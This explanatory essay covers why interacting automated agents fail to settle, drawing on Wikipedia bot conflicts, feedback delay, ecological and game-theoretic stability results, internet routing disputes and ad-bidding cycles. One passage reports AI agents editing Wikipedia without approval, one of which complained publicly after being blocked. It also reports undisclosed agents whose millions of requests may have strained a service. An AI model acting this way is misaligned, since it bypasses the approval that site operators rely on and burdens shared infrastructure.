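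In early 2013 many editions began taking these links from Wikidata, a shared database with one record for each subject. That record needs only 50 links for the same article, and renaming the article in one language affects only one of them. The number of links now grows in proportion to the number of languages instead of roughly with its square.

The switch made the old lists redundant, and a bot called Addbot removed them. Its operator, Adam Shoreland, applied to the Bot Approvals Group on February 14, 2013, and the group approved the task within two days. Between March 5 and 25, Addbot reverted 146,614 contributions by other bots on English Wikipedia. This was the largest conflict between bots ever recorded by number of reverts, but Addbot was doing what the community had agreed to and met no major objections. The count of 146,614 is higher than Geiger and Halfaker's own total for English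 articles for all of 2013, so the two must use different counting rules.

Reverts between bots fell sharply once the lists were gone:

| Reverts between bots in articles | 2010 | 2013 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 13,512 | 99,694 | 13,245 |
| Chinese Wikipedia | – | 19,089 | 196 |

Tsvetkova and colleagues believe that the conflict they observed no longer occurs on Wikipedia. Bots had less work to do on links there, but much of the automation moved to Wikidata. Piscopo (2018) found that by October 2017, 407 bots had made about 385 million edits to Wikidata, or 69% of its total. Wikidata requires bots to be approved after a trial of 50 to 250 edits, and limits how much unapproved bots can edit.

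Piscopo didn't count reverts, so it isn't clear whether some of the conflict moved to Wikidata. People may never look at most of what bots add there, which could make a slow exchange of reverts like Mathbot's even harder to notice.

### Agents that arrive without approval

English Wikipedia now has roughly 300 accounts with bot status and more than 400 former ones. Agents that run on language models have also begun to edit, sometimes without approval. One of them, TomWikiAssist, wrote articles on subjects including AI safety until editors blocked it in March 2026 as an unapproved bot. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes how it then published blog posts complaining about the ban. Gizmodo noted that the agent's operator told 404 Media he "might have suggested" the subject, so the agent may not have decided to complain on its own.

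Later that month, editors tightened the rules on AI-generated text. The new guideline, quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), forbids using language models to generate or rewrite articles, except for basic copyediting of an editor's own writing and for translation. According to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026), more than 40 editors took part in the discussion, and the editor who proposed the rule mentioned AI agents as part of the problem. *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that the ban was still in force in October.

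That same month, the Wikimedia Foundation said it had found undisclosed and unapproved edits by agents it believed OpenAI was operating. Almost all were tests, and none appeared on pages that general readers see, according to the statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). In some edits, the agents tried to use a citation tool to fetch data from other sites, as Greig (2026) reports in *Wikimedia Foundation*. The Foundation described no conflict between these agents and Wikipedia's own bots. It was more concerned about security and the volume of traffic. The agents made millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage of one of the Foundation's services in May. Approval works only if operators come forward, and the Foundation asked AI companies to make their agents easy for websites to identify.

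## Why agents that react to one another may never settle

Mathbot and FrescoBot had incompatible rules, but even agents that want the same outcome can fail to settle if they react strongly to outdated information.

### Two controllers with a delayed reading

Suppose two programs control the temperature of a server room, and both aim for 20°C. Every minute, each program looks at a reading that is one minute old and changes the temperature by a fixed share of the error it sees. If the two shares add up to K, then

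next error = current error − K × previous error

An open door briefly makes the room 10 degrees too warm. K is 0.6 if each program corrects 30% of the error, and 1.2 if each corrects 60%.

| Minute | Error in degrees, K = 0.6 | Error in degrees, K = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | −2 |
| 3 | −2 | −14 |
| 4 | −4.4 | −11.6 |
| 5 | −3.2 | 5.2 |
| 6 | −0.6 | 19.1 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 12.9 |
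| 8 | 1.7 | −10.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −25.5 |

Nothing happens in the first minute because the programs are still using a reading from before the door opened. With the stronger reaction, they then cool the room by 12 degrees, which leaves it 2 degrees too cold. But their next reading still shows the room 10 degrees too warm, so they cool it by another 12. Each overshoot causes a larger one in the other direction.

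With a delay of one minute, errors die out only if K, the sum of the shares of the error that each program corrects, is below 1. A single program that corrects 60% of the error has a K of 0.6, so it settles, but two copies have a K of 1.2 and do not. If each program corrects 30%, a room can have at most three before errors stop dying out. Halving each program's share whenever the number of programs doubled would keep K constant, but each program would need a count of the others.

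### Two agents on a radio network

In *Taming the Agentic RAN*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) looked for this kind of feedback in a 5G base station that divides its capacity into 51 blocks. One agent protected the response time of a group of users by enlarging their quota of blocks. A second agent saved energy by lowering the cap on the total number of blocks in use whenever much of the capacity looked idle. A larger quota creates idle capacity, which prompts the energy agent to lower the cap. That slows traffic, so the response-time agent enlarges the quota again. Neither agent had information about the other, each acted every five seconds, and the delay around the loop was about seven seconds.

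The researchers ran four arrangements five times each. Every run lasted six minutes and included two surges in traffic. The swings below are in blocks and leave out the first 40 seconds:

| Arrangement | Swing in quota | Swing in cap | Swing in cap, second surge | Time other users fell below their speed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6% |
| Response-time agent alone | 19.0 | 0 | 0 | 55.0% |
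| Both agents | 10.4 | 8.4 | 2.0 | 40.2% |
| Both agents and an arbiter | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3% |

Natanzi and Tang conclude that the agents together produced swings in the cap that neither produced alone. However, the response-time agent can't change the cap, so its score of zero was guaranteed, and the energy agent never ran alone. The quota swung more and the other users fared worse with one agent than with two. During the second surge, the cap moved in only three of the five runs, and in two of those it moved by at most one step. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of an interaction failure than the figure of 8.4 suggests.

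The arbiter was a small program that checked every proposed change. It rejected a change if it would push the quotas over the cap, or if the same setting had changed in the past eight seconds. The eight-second wait gave earlier changes time to show up in the readings. Of 548 rejections, 537 were for breaking the cap and 11 for coming too soon. The arbiter didn't improve response times, which missed their target 93% of the time with the arbiter and 83% with no agents. Natanzi and Tang attribute the high miss rates in every arrangement to noise in the simulated radio.

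The paper also notes that it tested only one cell and two agents with fixed rules. It did not vary the delay or the size of the agents' steps, and it leaves open how conflicts grow with the number of agents.

### May's condition for large systems

When many agents interact, a disturbance can travel through a long chain of reactions and come back to where it started, so checking each pair separately isn't enough. In 1972 the ecologist Robert May asked when a large system returns to balance after a small disturbance. May treated the effects of the parts on one another as random numbers, as likely to be positive as negative. *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (2026) gives the resulting condition for stability as

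σ√(nC) < d

Here n is the number of parts, C is the share of pairs that interact, and σ is the typical strength of an interaction. The damping, d, is how strongly each part returns to its resting level when the other parts don't affect it.

Suppose the damping is 1 and 10% of pairs interact, so C is 0.1. With 100 parts, √(nC) is about 3.2, so σ must stay below about 0.32. With 1,000 parts, √(nC) is 10, so σ must stay below 0.1. But the larger system also gives each part about 100 partners instead of 10. If each of the 1,000 parts has only 10 partners, C is about 0.01 and the limit on σ stays at about 0.32.

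The limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of partners because random effects partly cancel out. The programs in the server room all correct the same error in the same direction, so their effects don't cancel, and how strongly each can safely react is inversely proportional to the number of programs.

In large systems, the shift from stable to unstable at the threshold is abrupt. The Allesina Lab, an ecology research group, describes May's systems as almost surely stable on one side and almost surely unstable on the other. A system that crosses the threshold doesn't necessarily collapse, because it may move to another balance or into a cycle.

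Real systems do not have random connections, and ecologists have argued about May's result since he published it. *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems* (2024) notes that rainforests, which have many strongly connected species, tend to be stable, while sparser arctic communities often fluctuate widely. It also shows that some random systems become more stable as they grow. According to *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026), May's model was meant to provoke researchers into looking for what keeps real ecosystems stable.

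Stability depends partly on the type of interaction. *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* proves that networks of predators and prey can be arbitrarily large and still be stable if each pair is tightly coupled. More prey feed more predators, which then reduce the prey, so the pair counteracts a disturbance. Competition is destabilising because when one competitor's population shrinks, the other's grows and shrinks the first further. But predator–prey networks with a realistic structure were less likely to be stable than randomly connected ones. Nobody can use May's condition to calculate a safe number of agents without first measuring how those agents affect one another.

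### Learning in games with many players

Agents that learn also change how they react. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, studied players who repeat a game many times with fixed, randomly drawn payoffs. Each player scores every action by what it would have earned in the past and favours actions with higher scores. Old results fade from the scores at a rate α, and β measures how strongly players favour higher-scoring actions.

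Some groups settled on fixed strategies and others went round in cycles. Many became chaotic, which means that their behaviour never settled into a repeating pattern and that tiny differences at the start could lead to very different play later. If the players' payoffs are unrelated, they settle on a single outcome only if

α/β > √(e(p − 1))

where p is the number of players and e is about 2.718. The ratio must exceed 1.6 for two players and 16.5 for 101. The larger group therefore has to forget ten times as fast, or react a tenth as strongly. For players with opposing interests, the range of conditions that prevents settling grows with the same square root. Players with shared interests tend to end up in one of several stable outcomes instead of in chaos.

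These formulas assume that every player affects every other and has a huge number of possible actions. Sanders and colleagues could simulate no more than five players, with four actions each, because the table of payoffs grows so quickly. A game with ten players and ten actions each would need a table of 100 billion payoffs. In the simulations, the unstable range grew as the number of players rose from two to five, but with so few actions it was smaller than the theory predicted.

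Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, dropped the assumption that everyone affects everyone. Their agents play only against their neighbours in a network. Each has an exploration rate T, and a higher rate makes it spread its choices more evenly instead of concentrating on the action that looks best. The agents are certain to settle if, for each of them,

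T > δ × number of neighbours

where δ is the most that one neighbour can alter the agent's reward by changing its action. In a ring, every agent has two neighbours however many agents there are. If all agents are connected, each new one adds a neighbour for everybody. In simulations, the exploration needed for stability stayed flat as the ring grew and rose in proportion to the number of agents when all were connected.

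Exploring more helps agents settle, but it also means they more often take actions they have reason to think are worse. The condition is stricter than necessary in some games. If every pair of neighbours has exactly opposed interests, any amount of exploration is enough. Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, extended the work to random networks and again found that large groups can settle if their interactions are limited.

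### Drivers who all switch roads

Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, studied a simpler choice, between two roads. Travel time on each road rises in proportion to the number of drivers using it. Every day, all drivers see the previous day's travel times and shift towards the faster road by the same rule. If x is today's share of drivers on the first road, tomorrow's share is

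x / (x + (1 − x)e^(a(x − b)))

Here b is the share at which both roads are equally fast, and a is total demand multiplied by a measure of how quickly drivers learn. The drivers settle if a is below 2/(b(1 − b)), which is 8 when the roads are identical.

Suppose the roads are identical and 60% of drivers start on the first one. If a is 4, the share falls to 50.1% the next day and then stays at about half. Tripling the number of drivers on the same roads raises a to 12. The share then goes from 60% to 31%, 81%, 9% and 93% over the next four days, and ends up alternating between about 7% and 93%, as almost everyone on the crowded road switches to the other each day. Internet routes and automated bids can swing for similar reasons.

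Over a month, each road would still carry half the traffic on average, so the problem wouldn't show up in monthly totals. But the average driver's journey would take about 74% longer than with an even split, and this increase approaches 100% as demand grows. If the balance isn't an even split, high enough demand makes the drivers' choices chaotic. With a balance of 70%, the choices stop settling when a reaches about 9.5. As demand rises further, they repeat every two days, then every four, and eventually become chaotic.

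Adding drivers causes this only because the roads stay the same size. If the capacity of both roads doubled along with the number of drivers, *a* would not change. The model also has every driver reconsider on the same day. If only a random tenth reconsidered each day, the first shift would be about a tenth as large, and the roads could carry far more traffic before the swings began.

Slower learning raises the threshold but doesn't remove it. Drivers could also shrink their adjustments over time, but Chotibut and colleagues show that a large population might take impractically long to settle, and that a population that keeps growing fast enough never would. They cite simulations in which just 20 devices choosing among three wireless networks failed to settle under similar learning rules.

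### When large populations smooth out

Adding agents can also make a system steadier, because chance differences between them average out. Suppose N drivers each toss a coin to choose between two identical roads, and each driver's travel time in minutes equals the number of drivers on the same road. The average travel time is (N + 1)/2 minutes, compared with N/2 for an even split. Choosing at random therefore adds 50% to the average with two drivers but only 1% with 100.

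*When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) proves that, in a broad class of road networks, drivers who choose routes selfishly do almost as well in very light and very heavy traffic as they would if a planner had assigned their routes. This result describes how good the balance is once drivers reach it, so it is compatible with the wild swings on two roads.

Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, asked whether a very large and varied population would settle when its agents repeatedly chose between two options. No single agent could noticeably affect the outcome, and agents differed in their starting habits and how fast they learned. If all of them learned slowly enough, the population settled. If all learned fast and the two options had different costs, it became chaotic. Chaos emerged even in a simulation with 999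 types of agent, where the fastest learned seven times as fast as the slowest. A population can therefore swing widely even when each agent has little influence, if everyone responds to the same signal.

Other results are more reassuring. *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games* (2025) proves that large populations of agents that learn differently can converge in both competitive and cooperative settings. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2023) found in *Memory loss can prevent chaos in games dynamics* that forgetting past results can prevent chaos when agents choose between two resources, which fits the finding that players with long memories are less stable.

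The outcome can depend on details of the learning rule. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, compared three rules that are equivalent when agents adjust continuously but can behave very differently when agents adjust in separate steps, even in a game with two players and two actions. A proof that assumes continuous adjustment may therefore not apply to software that acts once a minute.

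### Coupling, influence, reaction strength and delay

Whether a larger group is less stable depends on how much stronger its combined reaction becomes. If each agent reacts as strongly as before, doubling the number of agents has these effects:

| How the agents affect one another | Combined reaction when their number doubles |
|---|---|
| All correct the same reading in the same direction | Doubles |
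| Each has random effects on a fixed share of the others | Rises by about 41% |
| Each affects a fixed number of neighbours | Stays the same |
| All respond to one signal, but each agent's influence halves | Stays the same |

The longer the delay, the less strongly the group can react and still settle. In the server room, K must stay below 2 if the programs act on the current temperature, below 1 if the reading is a minute old, and below about 0.62 if it is two minutes old. An agent that takes a minute to think adds that minute to the delay, so careful reasoning can make a group less stable even if it improves each decision. If all the programs wait for their last change to show up in the reading before they act again, the limit returns to 2, but they correct errors less often.

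## Internet routing between independent networks

The Internet's networks react to one another's routing decisions automatically, after a delay and with no central controller. Routing has stayed largely stable as the number of networks grew from about 11,500 in 2001 to 77,900 in January 2026, although such a system could keep changing routes forever without settling.

Each of these networks, called an autonomous system, belongs to one organisation, such as an internet provider, a company or a university. Routers at its edge exchange messages with neighbouring networks using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). According to *A Day in the Life of BGP* (Huston, 2025), the aim is for every network to be able to reach a similar set of destinations, although each takes its own paths to them.

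Suppose a university connects to a regional provider. The university's router announces a prefix, which is a block of addresses such as the 256 that begin with 192.0.2. The provider's router adds the provider's number to the announcement and passes it on. Each later network does the same, so the announcement carries a list of the networks along the path.

A router often receives several routes to the same prefix. It discards any that already list its own network, because those would form a loop. It picks one of the rest and announces only that one. If the chosen route later disappears, the router switches to the best route it still has stored and announces the change. If it has none left, it sends a withdrawal.

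Routers normally choose the route with the shortest list of networks, but operators can set policies that override this, for example to use a cheaper link. Most operators keep these policies private. Once an operator has set its policies, its routers switch routes without a person approving each change.

### Preferences with no stable outcome

Suppose networks A, B and C each have a direct link to network D and links to one another. A would rather reach D through B than directly, B would rather go through C, and C would rather go through A. None of them accepts a route through both of the others. Gao and Rexford (2001), in *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination*, give an example of this kind, and it never settles:

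| Step | What happens | A's route to D | B's route to D | C's route to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starting point | through B | direct | direct |
| 1 | B switches to its preferred route through C | through B | through C | direct |
| 2 | A can no longer use B's direct link | direct | through C | direct |
| 3 | C switches to its preferred route through A | direct | through C | through A |
| 4 | B can no longer use C's direct link | direct | direct | through A |
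| 5 | A switches to its preferred route through B | through B | direct | through A |
| 6 | C can no longer use A's direct link | through B | direct | direct |

Step 6 restores the starting point, so the cycle repeats. No other combination is stable either. If A went directly, C would go through A, so B would have to go directly, and A would then switch to B. If A went through B, C would have to go directly, so B would switch to C. But A can go through B only when B uses its direct link, so A would have to change its route too.

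Any one network could end the cycle by preferring its direct link. If C did this, B would route through C, A would use its own direct link, and no network would have a reason to change.

Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002), in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing*, call such a circle a dispute wheel. Each network in it ranks a route through the next network at least as high as its own alternative. They prove that without a dispute wheel, there is exactly one stable outcome, and the networks always reach it, whatever order their messages arrive in.

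A dispute wheel doesn't always prevent networks from settling on routes. Two networks that each prefer to go through the other have two stable outcomes, and which one they reach depends on timing. But Griffin and colleagues describe four networks that settle on routes to a fifth, then can never settle once one link fails. Such a conflict could therefore stay hidden for years.

These conflicts are hard to find in advance. Operators would have to reveal their policies, and even then, deciding whether a stable outcome exists is NP-complete, meaning no known method is fast in every case. If n networks all had links to one another, they could form n(n−1)(n−2)/3 circles of three, each an opportunity for conflict. There would be 240 such circles for ten networks and 323,400 for 100, because the count grows roughly with the cube of the number of networks, faster than the number of pairs.

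Yet around 2001, researchers knew of no case in which conflicting policies had kept real networks switching routes endlessly. Griffin and colleagues added that nobody knew whether such conflicts had caused any of the instability engineers had observed.

### Why business relationships prevent most conflicts

Gao and Rexford suggested that commercial incentives might explain this. Most links between networks are one of two kinds: a customer pays a provider to reach the rest of the Internet, or two peers carry traffic between their customers for free. The networks are certain to settle if they meet three conditions:

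- A network passes on routes from its customers to everyone, but passes on routes from its providers and peers only to its customers.
- It prefers a route through a customer to a route through a peer or provider.
- No network is a provider to its own provider, either directly or through a chain of others.

Under these conditions, routes through customers settle first, from the bottom of the hierarchy up. A network's customer routes depend only on its customers' choices, which depend on their own customers' choices, and no chain of customers leads back to the network where it began. Routes through peers and providers then settle from the top down. Routes are still guaranteed to settle if links or whole networks disappear.

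In the example, suppose D is a customer of A, B and C. Under the second condition, A may prefer B's route to its own direct one only if B is also its customer. For all three networks to prefer a neighbor's route in this way, B would have to be A's customer, C would have to be B's and A would have to be C's. The third condition forbids that circle, so at least one of the three networks must be breaking the second.

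These conditions don't depend on the number of networks. A network can follow the first two without knowing anyone else's policy, and it has a financial reason to, because it doesn't have to pay a customer to carry traffic. Wikipedia's approval process doesn't similarly guarantee that bots won't clash.

Griffin and colleagues point out that the incentive is weaker where one company owns several networks, because payments between them may mean little. The conditions also guarantee only that the networks will eventually settle, not how soon.

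### The search through dead routes

Suppose D goes offline. A, B and C lose their direct routes to D, but each still has old routes stored that go through the others. A switches to its route through B, while B might switch to its route through A. Each announces its new route, then detects that the other's route leads back to itself. They move on to longer routes, which don't reach D either, until no routes are left.

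*Delayed Internet Routing Convergence* (Labovitz, Ahuja and colleagues, 2001) works through such a case with three networks and an unlucky order of messages. It took 48 steps for all three networks to stop trying to find a route.

In the worst case, the networks try every possible route. If n networks all link to one another and to the destination, each has about e × (n−1)! routes that never visit a network twice, where (n−1)! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n−1. That is 5 routes with three networks, 65 with five and 986,410 with ten. Labovitz and colleagues considered this worst case unlikely in practice, because it requires links between all the networks and messages that arrive in an especially bad order.

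A timer prevents most of this. After announcing a route to a neighbour, a router usually waits about 30 seconds before announcing another one for the same prefix. During the wait it receives updates from all its neighbours, so the networks together rule out the short routes that no longer work before trying longer ones. The number of rounds in the search then grows roughly in proportion to the number of networks, instead of with its factorial.

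If each of the 77,900 networks had a link to every other, even that would take about 27 days at 30 seconds a round. Real searches are much shorter because most networks have few neighbours and most routes pass through only about four networks.

To measure the delay, Labovitz and colleagues announced and withdrew their own test prefixes over two years, creating more than 250,000 artificial faults, and recorded how more than 25 providers responded. Switching to a backup route took three minutes on average and sometimes up to fifteen. Providers settled within 90 seconds in 70% of cases when a new or shorter route appeared, but in only 5% when a route vanished or got longer. Routers switch to a new short route immediately because it beats the old ones, but when a route vanishes or gets longer, they still have old routes to try.

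These delays affected users. Less than 1% of test messages to 100 websites were lost before a fault, but up to 32% were lost just after it, even though a working backup route existed. The measurements covered only a few test prefixes, a weakness of early studies that Oliveira, Zhang and colleagues (2009) also point out in *Quantifying Path Exploration in the Internet*.

Part of the delay arose because most routers were designed to check for circular routes only when they received an announcement. If a router also checked before sending, it could detect that its neighbour was already on the path and send a withdrawal without waiting for the timer. In simulations, this change let networks of every size tested settle within one 30-second round, so the delay no longer grew with the number of networks. At least one manufacturer planned to adopt the check, but at least one also applied the timer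 to withdrawals, which would cancel the benefit.

### Updates and the growth of the network

An update is any message that announces or withdraws a route. Networks need updates to route around a broken cable, so an update, like a revert on Wikipedia, isn't necessarily a failure. But a slow search for a new route or a flapping link (one that repeatedly fails and recovers) can turn one event into many updates that every router has to process. The number of updates is therefore a rough measure of instability.

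In 2005, daily routing updates at a measuring point inside the Australian company Telstra almost doubled, while the number of prefixes grew by only 18%. This implies that updates grew as about the fourth power of the number of prefixes. The engineers who reported the increase warned that routers would need major upgrades within three to five years.

*BGP churn evolution*, by Elmokashfi, Kvalbein and Dovrolis, examined a longer record of 1.2 billion updates from the backbone networks of AT&T, Sprint, Level 3 and France Telecom between 2003 and 2008. About 40% of the updates were duplicates of the previous announcement. Surges at one network were almost unrelated to surges at another, which suggests that most had local causes. Measurements from a single point, like Telstra's, can therefore misrepresent the Internet as a whole.

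At AT&T, for example, 148 prefixes, or about 0.1% of the total, produced half of all updates from December 2003 to March 2005. Some disappeared and returned about once a minute, probably because of a faulty link or a configuration mistake. At Level 3, the preferred path to a large Chinese network kept failing and recovering from March to August 2006. Level 3 used that path to reach more than 2,000 prefixes, and each changed route every 10 to 20 minutes. At that rate, one unstable path would produce at least 144,000 updates a day.

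After removing duplicates and surges of this kind, Elmokashfi and colleagues found that routine updates had grown by 20% to 80%, depending on the network, while the number of prefixes had grown by 125%. This implies an exponent between 0.2 and 0.7. However, they had removed many of the updates caused by avoidable problems, so the result describes everyday maintenance better than it describes failures.

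In the unfiltered data, peak load, measured in the busiest minute of the day, grew by 51% at France Telecom, 59% at AT&T and 259% at Level 3. The exponent for Level 3's peak is about 1.6, even though its routine updates grew more slowly than the number of prefixes. But Level 3's peaks doubled after it switched off the 30-second timer during this period, so network growth explains only part of the increase.

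Elmokashfi and Dhamdhere, in *Revisiting BGP Churn Growth*, extended the record to early 2012 and divided updates by the number of networks rather than prefixes. For IPv4, the older and larger of the Internet's two address systems, the rate had stayed at about 5 to 8 updates per network per day since 2006. With about 38,000 networks at the end of 2011, that came to 190,000 to 304,000 updates a day at each measuring point.

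APNIC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, reports in *BGP updates in 2025* (2026) that a measuring point at the edge of the internet received 15,000 to 20,000 IPv4 withdrawals a day from 2011 until mid-2022. The number then jumped briefly to about 75,000 before settling at 18,000 to 25,000. Over the same 15 years, the number of prefixes rose from 300,000 to 1.05 million, the January 2026 total in APNIC's *BGP in 2025* (2026). Daily withdrawals therefore fell from about 6 per 100 prefixes to about 2.

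| Measure of instability | Growth of the network | Growth of instability | Approximate exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All updates at Telstra, 2005 | Prefixes +18% | Almost +100% | 4 |
| Routine updates at four backbone networks, 2003–2008 | Prefixes +125% | +20% to +80% | 0.2 to 0.7 |
| Updates at five networks, 2006–2012 | Number of networks | In proportion | 1 |
| Withdrawals at one edge network, 2011–2026 | Prefixes +250% | About +20% | 0.2 |

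The third row has a higher exponent partly because it uses a different measure of size. The average network announced 7.8 prefixes in 2004, 9.7 in early 2012 and about 13.5 in January 2026, so instability that grows in proportion to the number of networks grows more slowly than the number of prefixes. In these records, the volume of routine messages grew faster than the network only in the single year at Telstra.

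### Why updates didn't grow faster

Elmokashfi and Dhamdhere explain the steady number of updates per network as a product of four quantities:

updates per network per day = A × n × P × (L − 1)

A is the share of networks whose routes change on a given day, n is how often each of those networks changes, P is the number of prefixes per network, and L is the average number of networks on a path. A router sends about L − 1 updates per change because longer paths offer more alternatives to search. Multiplying A, n, P and L − 1, using round values close to the measured ones, gives 0.2 × 1.2 × 9 × 3.1, or about 6.7 updates a day.

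None of the four depends directly on the number of networks. As the Internet grew, P rose but A fell. Networks added more links to one another, which can make a system less stable but here also gave traffic more ways around a fault. When one link failed, a nearby alternative often confined the change to a small area. L stayed between about 4 and 4.3 because new networks mostly attached to the existing core instead of lengthening the chain.

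The core is still small. In January 2026, about 66,500 of the 77,900 networks were edge networks that carried no traffic between others, and only nine had more than 1,000 neighbours. APNIC notes that a star-shaped network settles faster than one with many links in all directions, and reports that an unstable prefix now takes 20 to 50 seconds on average to settle. The earlier three-minute figure isn't directly comparable because it measured how long many providers took to settle after a deliberate fault.

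APNIC thinks the timer is the most likely reason updates have stayed so low, because it stops routers from announcing rapid changes one by one. The earlier backbone data only partly support this. Switching the timer off raised Level 3's total updates by a factor of 1.8, but at the networks studied it had no clear effect on peak load once duplicates and local faults were removed. The timer seems to suppress pathological bursts more than routine changes. Neither the timer nor the shape of the network fully explains why withdrawals barely rose while the number of networks doubled, and APNIC says it has no clear explanation.

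A few networks cause much of the remaining instability. In December 2025, 50 networks accounted for a third of all IPv4 updates, and fewer than 5% of the unstable prefixes accounted for half. Some of these prefixes stayed unstable for weeks. APNIC suspects much of the instability comes from networks negotiating over which of several paths to use, so milder versions of the A, B and C conflict may be common even if endless ones aren't.

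IPv6, the newer address system, is a useful comparison with IPv4 because the two run over mostly the same cables. Between 2008 and 2011, IPv6 routing updates and the IPv6 network both grew almost tenfold, so updates per network stayed at about 2 to 3 a day. Individual IPv6 networks changed routes more often than IPv4 ones, perhaps because some organisations were still treating IPv6 as an experiment.

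IPv6 faults can also last longer. At APNIC's measuring point, the share of IPv6 prefixes with daily updates jumped from 10% to 20% in early 2018, apparently because of a fault in a neighbouring network, and nobody fixed it until late 2022. When an IPv6 connection fails, most applications quickly switch to IPv4, so users don't notice, and a fault between networks can stay hidden for years.

### Small mistakes that spread

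Routing could collapse suddenly even when the average rate of updates is low. If updates arrive faster than a router can process them, a queue builds up and the router begins announcing out-of-date information. APNIC describes a possible cascade in which the router drops updates from its queue and sends traffic in circles. The circling traffic can fill the links and cause further outages, which produce more updates. BGP doesn't regularly resend old information, so a router that has missed an update may keep incorrect routing information.

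Other failures spread because networks accept the routes their neighbours announce. In April 1997, a router in a small American network, AS7007, took routes it had learned from others, split them into smaller blocks of addresses and announced them as its own. Routers always choose the route for the smallest block that contains an address, so they preferred these false routes to the genuine ones. The network's provider passed the false routes on, and traffic from much of the Internet flowed towards a network that couldn't deliver it. Some of the false routes continued to circulate even after engineers disconnected the router.

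A similar failure in June 2019 involved three networks. A regional provider in Pennsylvania used software that split routes into smaller blocks to control its own traffic. The split routes should never have left its network, but they reached a customer, a metals manufacturer, which passed them to its other provider, Verizon. Verizon accepted them and spread them widely, and traffic for Cloudflare, Amazon and others went through networks far too small to carry it.

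The manufacturer broke the first of Gao and Rexford's conditions by passing one provider's routes to another. Verizon had a normal business reason to favour routes from a paying customer. This preference helps networks settle on stable routes, but it can also help a leaked route spread, because each provider higher up the chain has a reason to choose it.

Each additional network is another place where someone can make a mistake, so the number of leaks might grow roughly in proportion to the number of networks. How far a leak spreads depends much more on whether a few large providers filter the routes they receive than on how many networks there are. If Verizon had rejected the manufacturer's routes, the same mistake would have had little effect.

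Splitting routes also burdens other networks when nothing goes wrong. About 544,000 of the 1.05 million IPv4 routes in January 2026 were for address blocks that sat within a larger block already being announced. Operators use these routes to steer traffic and as a basic defence against false routes, but every router in the core has to store them. APNIC compares this to the overuse of a common pasture. Splitting is also easy to reverse. In November 2025, the US Department of Agriculture withdrew 3,122 such routes in a day and was left with 23.

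### Ignoring unstable routes and checking their origin

Many large providers tried to limit instability with route damping. If a route changes too often, the router ignores further updates about it for a set period. This protects other networks from a link that repeatedly fails and recovers, but the router can also ignore a lasting repair. Labovitz and colleagues warned that this sometimes cut off destinations.

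The search through dead routes makes this more likely, because one failure can produce several updates. Guidelines at the time recommended that damping begin after at least four updates, and some providers sent an average of more than three after a single withdrawal. A destination that failed once and soon came back could therefore seem to be flapping, and it would look more unstable if its neighbours had more alternative routes to search.

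Damping doesn't solve conflicts between policies either. Griffin and colleagues explain that it would only slow the cycle between A, B and C, without revealing its cause to their operators.

Route-origin validation helps routers reject false announcements. The holder of a prefix publishes a signed record that names the network allowed to announce it and the smallest block that network may announce. Routers that check these records can reject any announcement that conflicts with them. A network that doesn't check still benefits if its providers do, because those providers don't pass the false route on to it.

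With such records in place, this check would have stopped the 1997 routes, which had the wrong network listed as their origin. The 2019 routes had the right origin, but routers could still have rejected them wherever the blocks were smaller than the record allowed. The check can't detect a leak that leaves both the origin and the block size unchanged, because it doesn't cover the rest of the path. Detecting that kind of leak requires information about which networks are customers of which others. Gao and Rexford proposed a public register of those relationships in 2001, although their purpose was to find circles of providers.

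## Bidding and pricing programs that respond to each other

Unlike internet routing, an online advertising auction has a central operator that can change the rules for everyone at once. When someone searches for "car rental", the search engine shows a few paid links along with the ordinary results. Advertisers have already bid on that phrase, and the engine ranks their links using those bids. An advertiser pays only when somebody clicks. Each bid stands until the advertiser changes it, so advertisers can watch the ranking and adjust their bids all day, and many use a program to do this.

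### Bids that climb and collapse

Overture, which ran search auctions until Yahoo bought it in 2003, generally charged advertisers what they bid. *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions* (Edelman and Ostrovsky, 2007) explains why bids under this rule never settle. Suppose a click is worth $0.60 to advertiser A and $0.80 to advertiser B, the minimum bid is $0.05, and bids rise a cent at a time.

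| What happens | A's bid | B's bid | Top link |
|---|---|---|---|
| B outbids A's limit | $0.60 | $0.61 | B |
| A takes second place at the lowest price | $0.05 | $0.61 | B |
| B cuts its bid to just above A's | $0.05 | $0.06 | B |
| A outbids B | $0.07 | $0.06 | A |
| B outbids A | $0.07 | $0.08 | B |
| 52 more raises | $0.59 | $0.60 | B |
| A can't go higher, so it drops again | $0.05 | $0.60 | B |

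B then cuts its bid to $0.06 and the climb starts again. If each raise took a minute, a full climb would last just under an hour.

Overture offered a program that bid on an advertiser's behalf. The advertiser entered the most it would pay, and the program raised the bid a cent at a time to reach the best ad position within that limit, then cut it whenever a lower bid would hold the same position. When two advertisers used such programs, a graph of their bids looked like the teeth of a saw. Edelman and Ostrovsky obtained a year of bids, beginning in June 2002, from 1,000 of Overture's top keyword markets and found this pattern for most keywords at most times.

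Because of the cycle, the advertiser that valued the top link most held it only half the time, and less when more than two advertisers were competing. Overture also lost money. In the example, the top price averages about $0.33 over a climb, while B would have paid more than $0.60 throughout.

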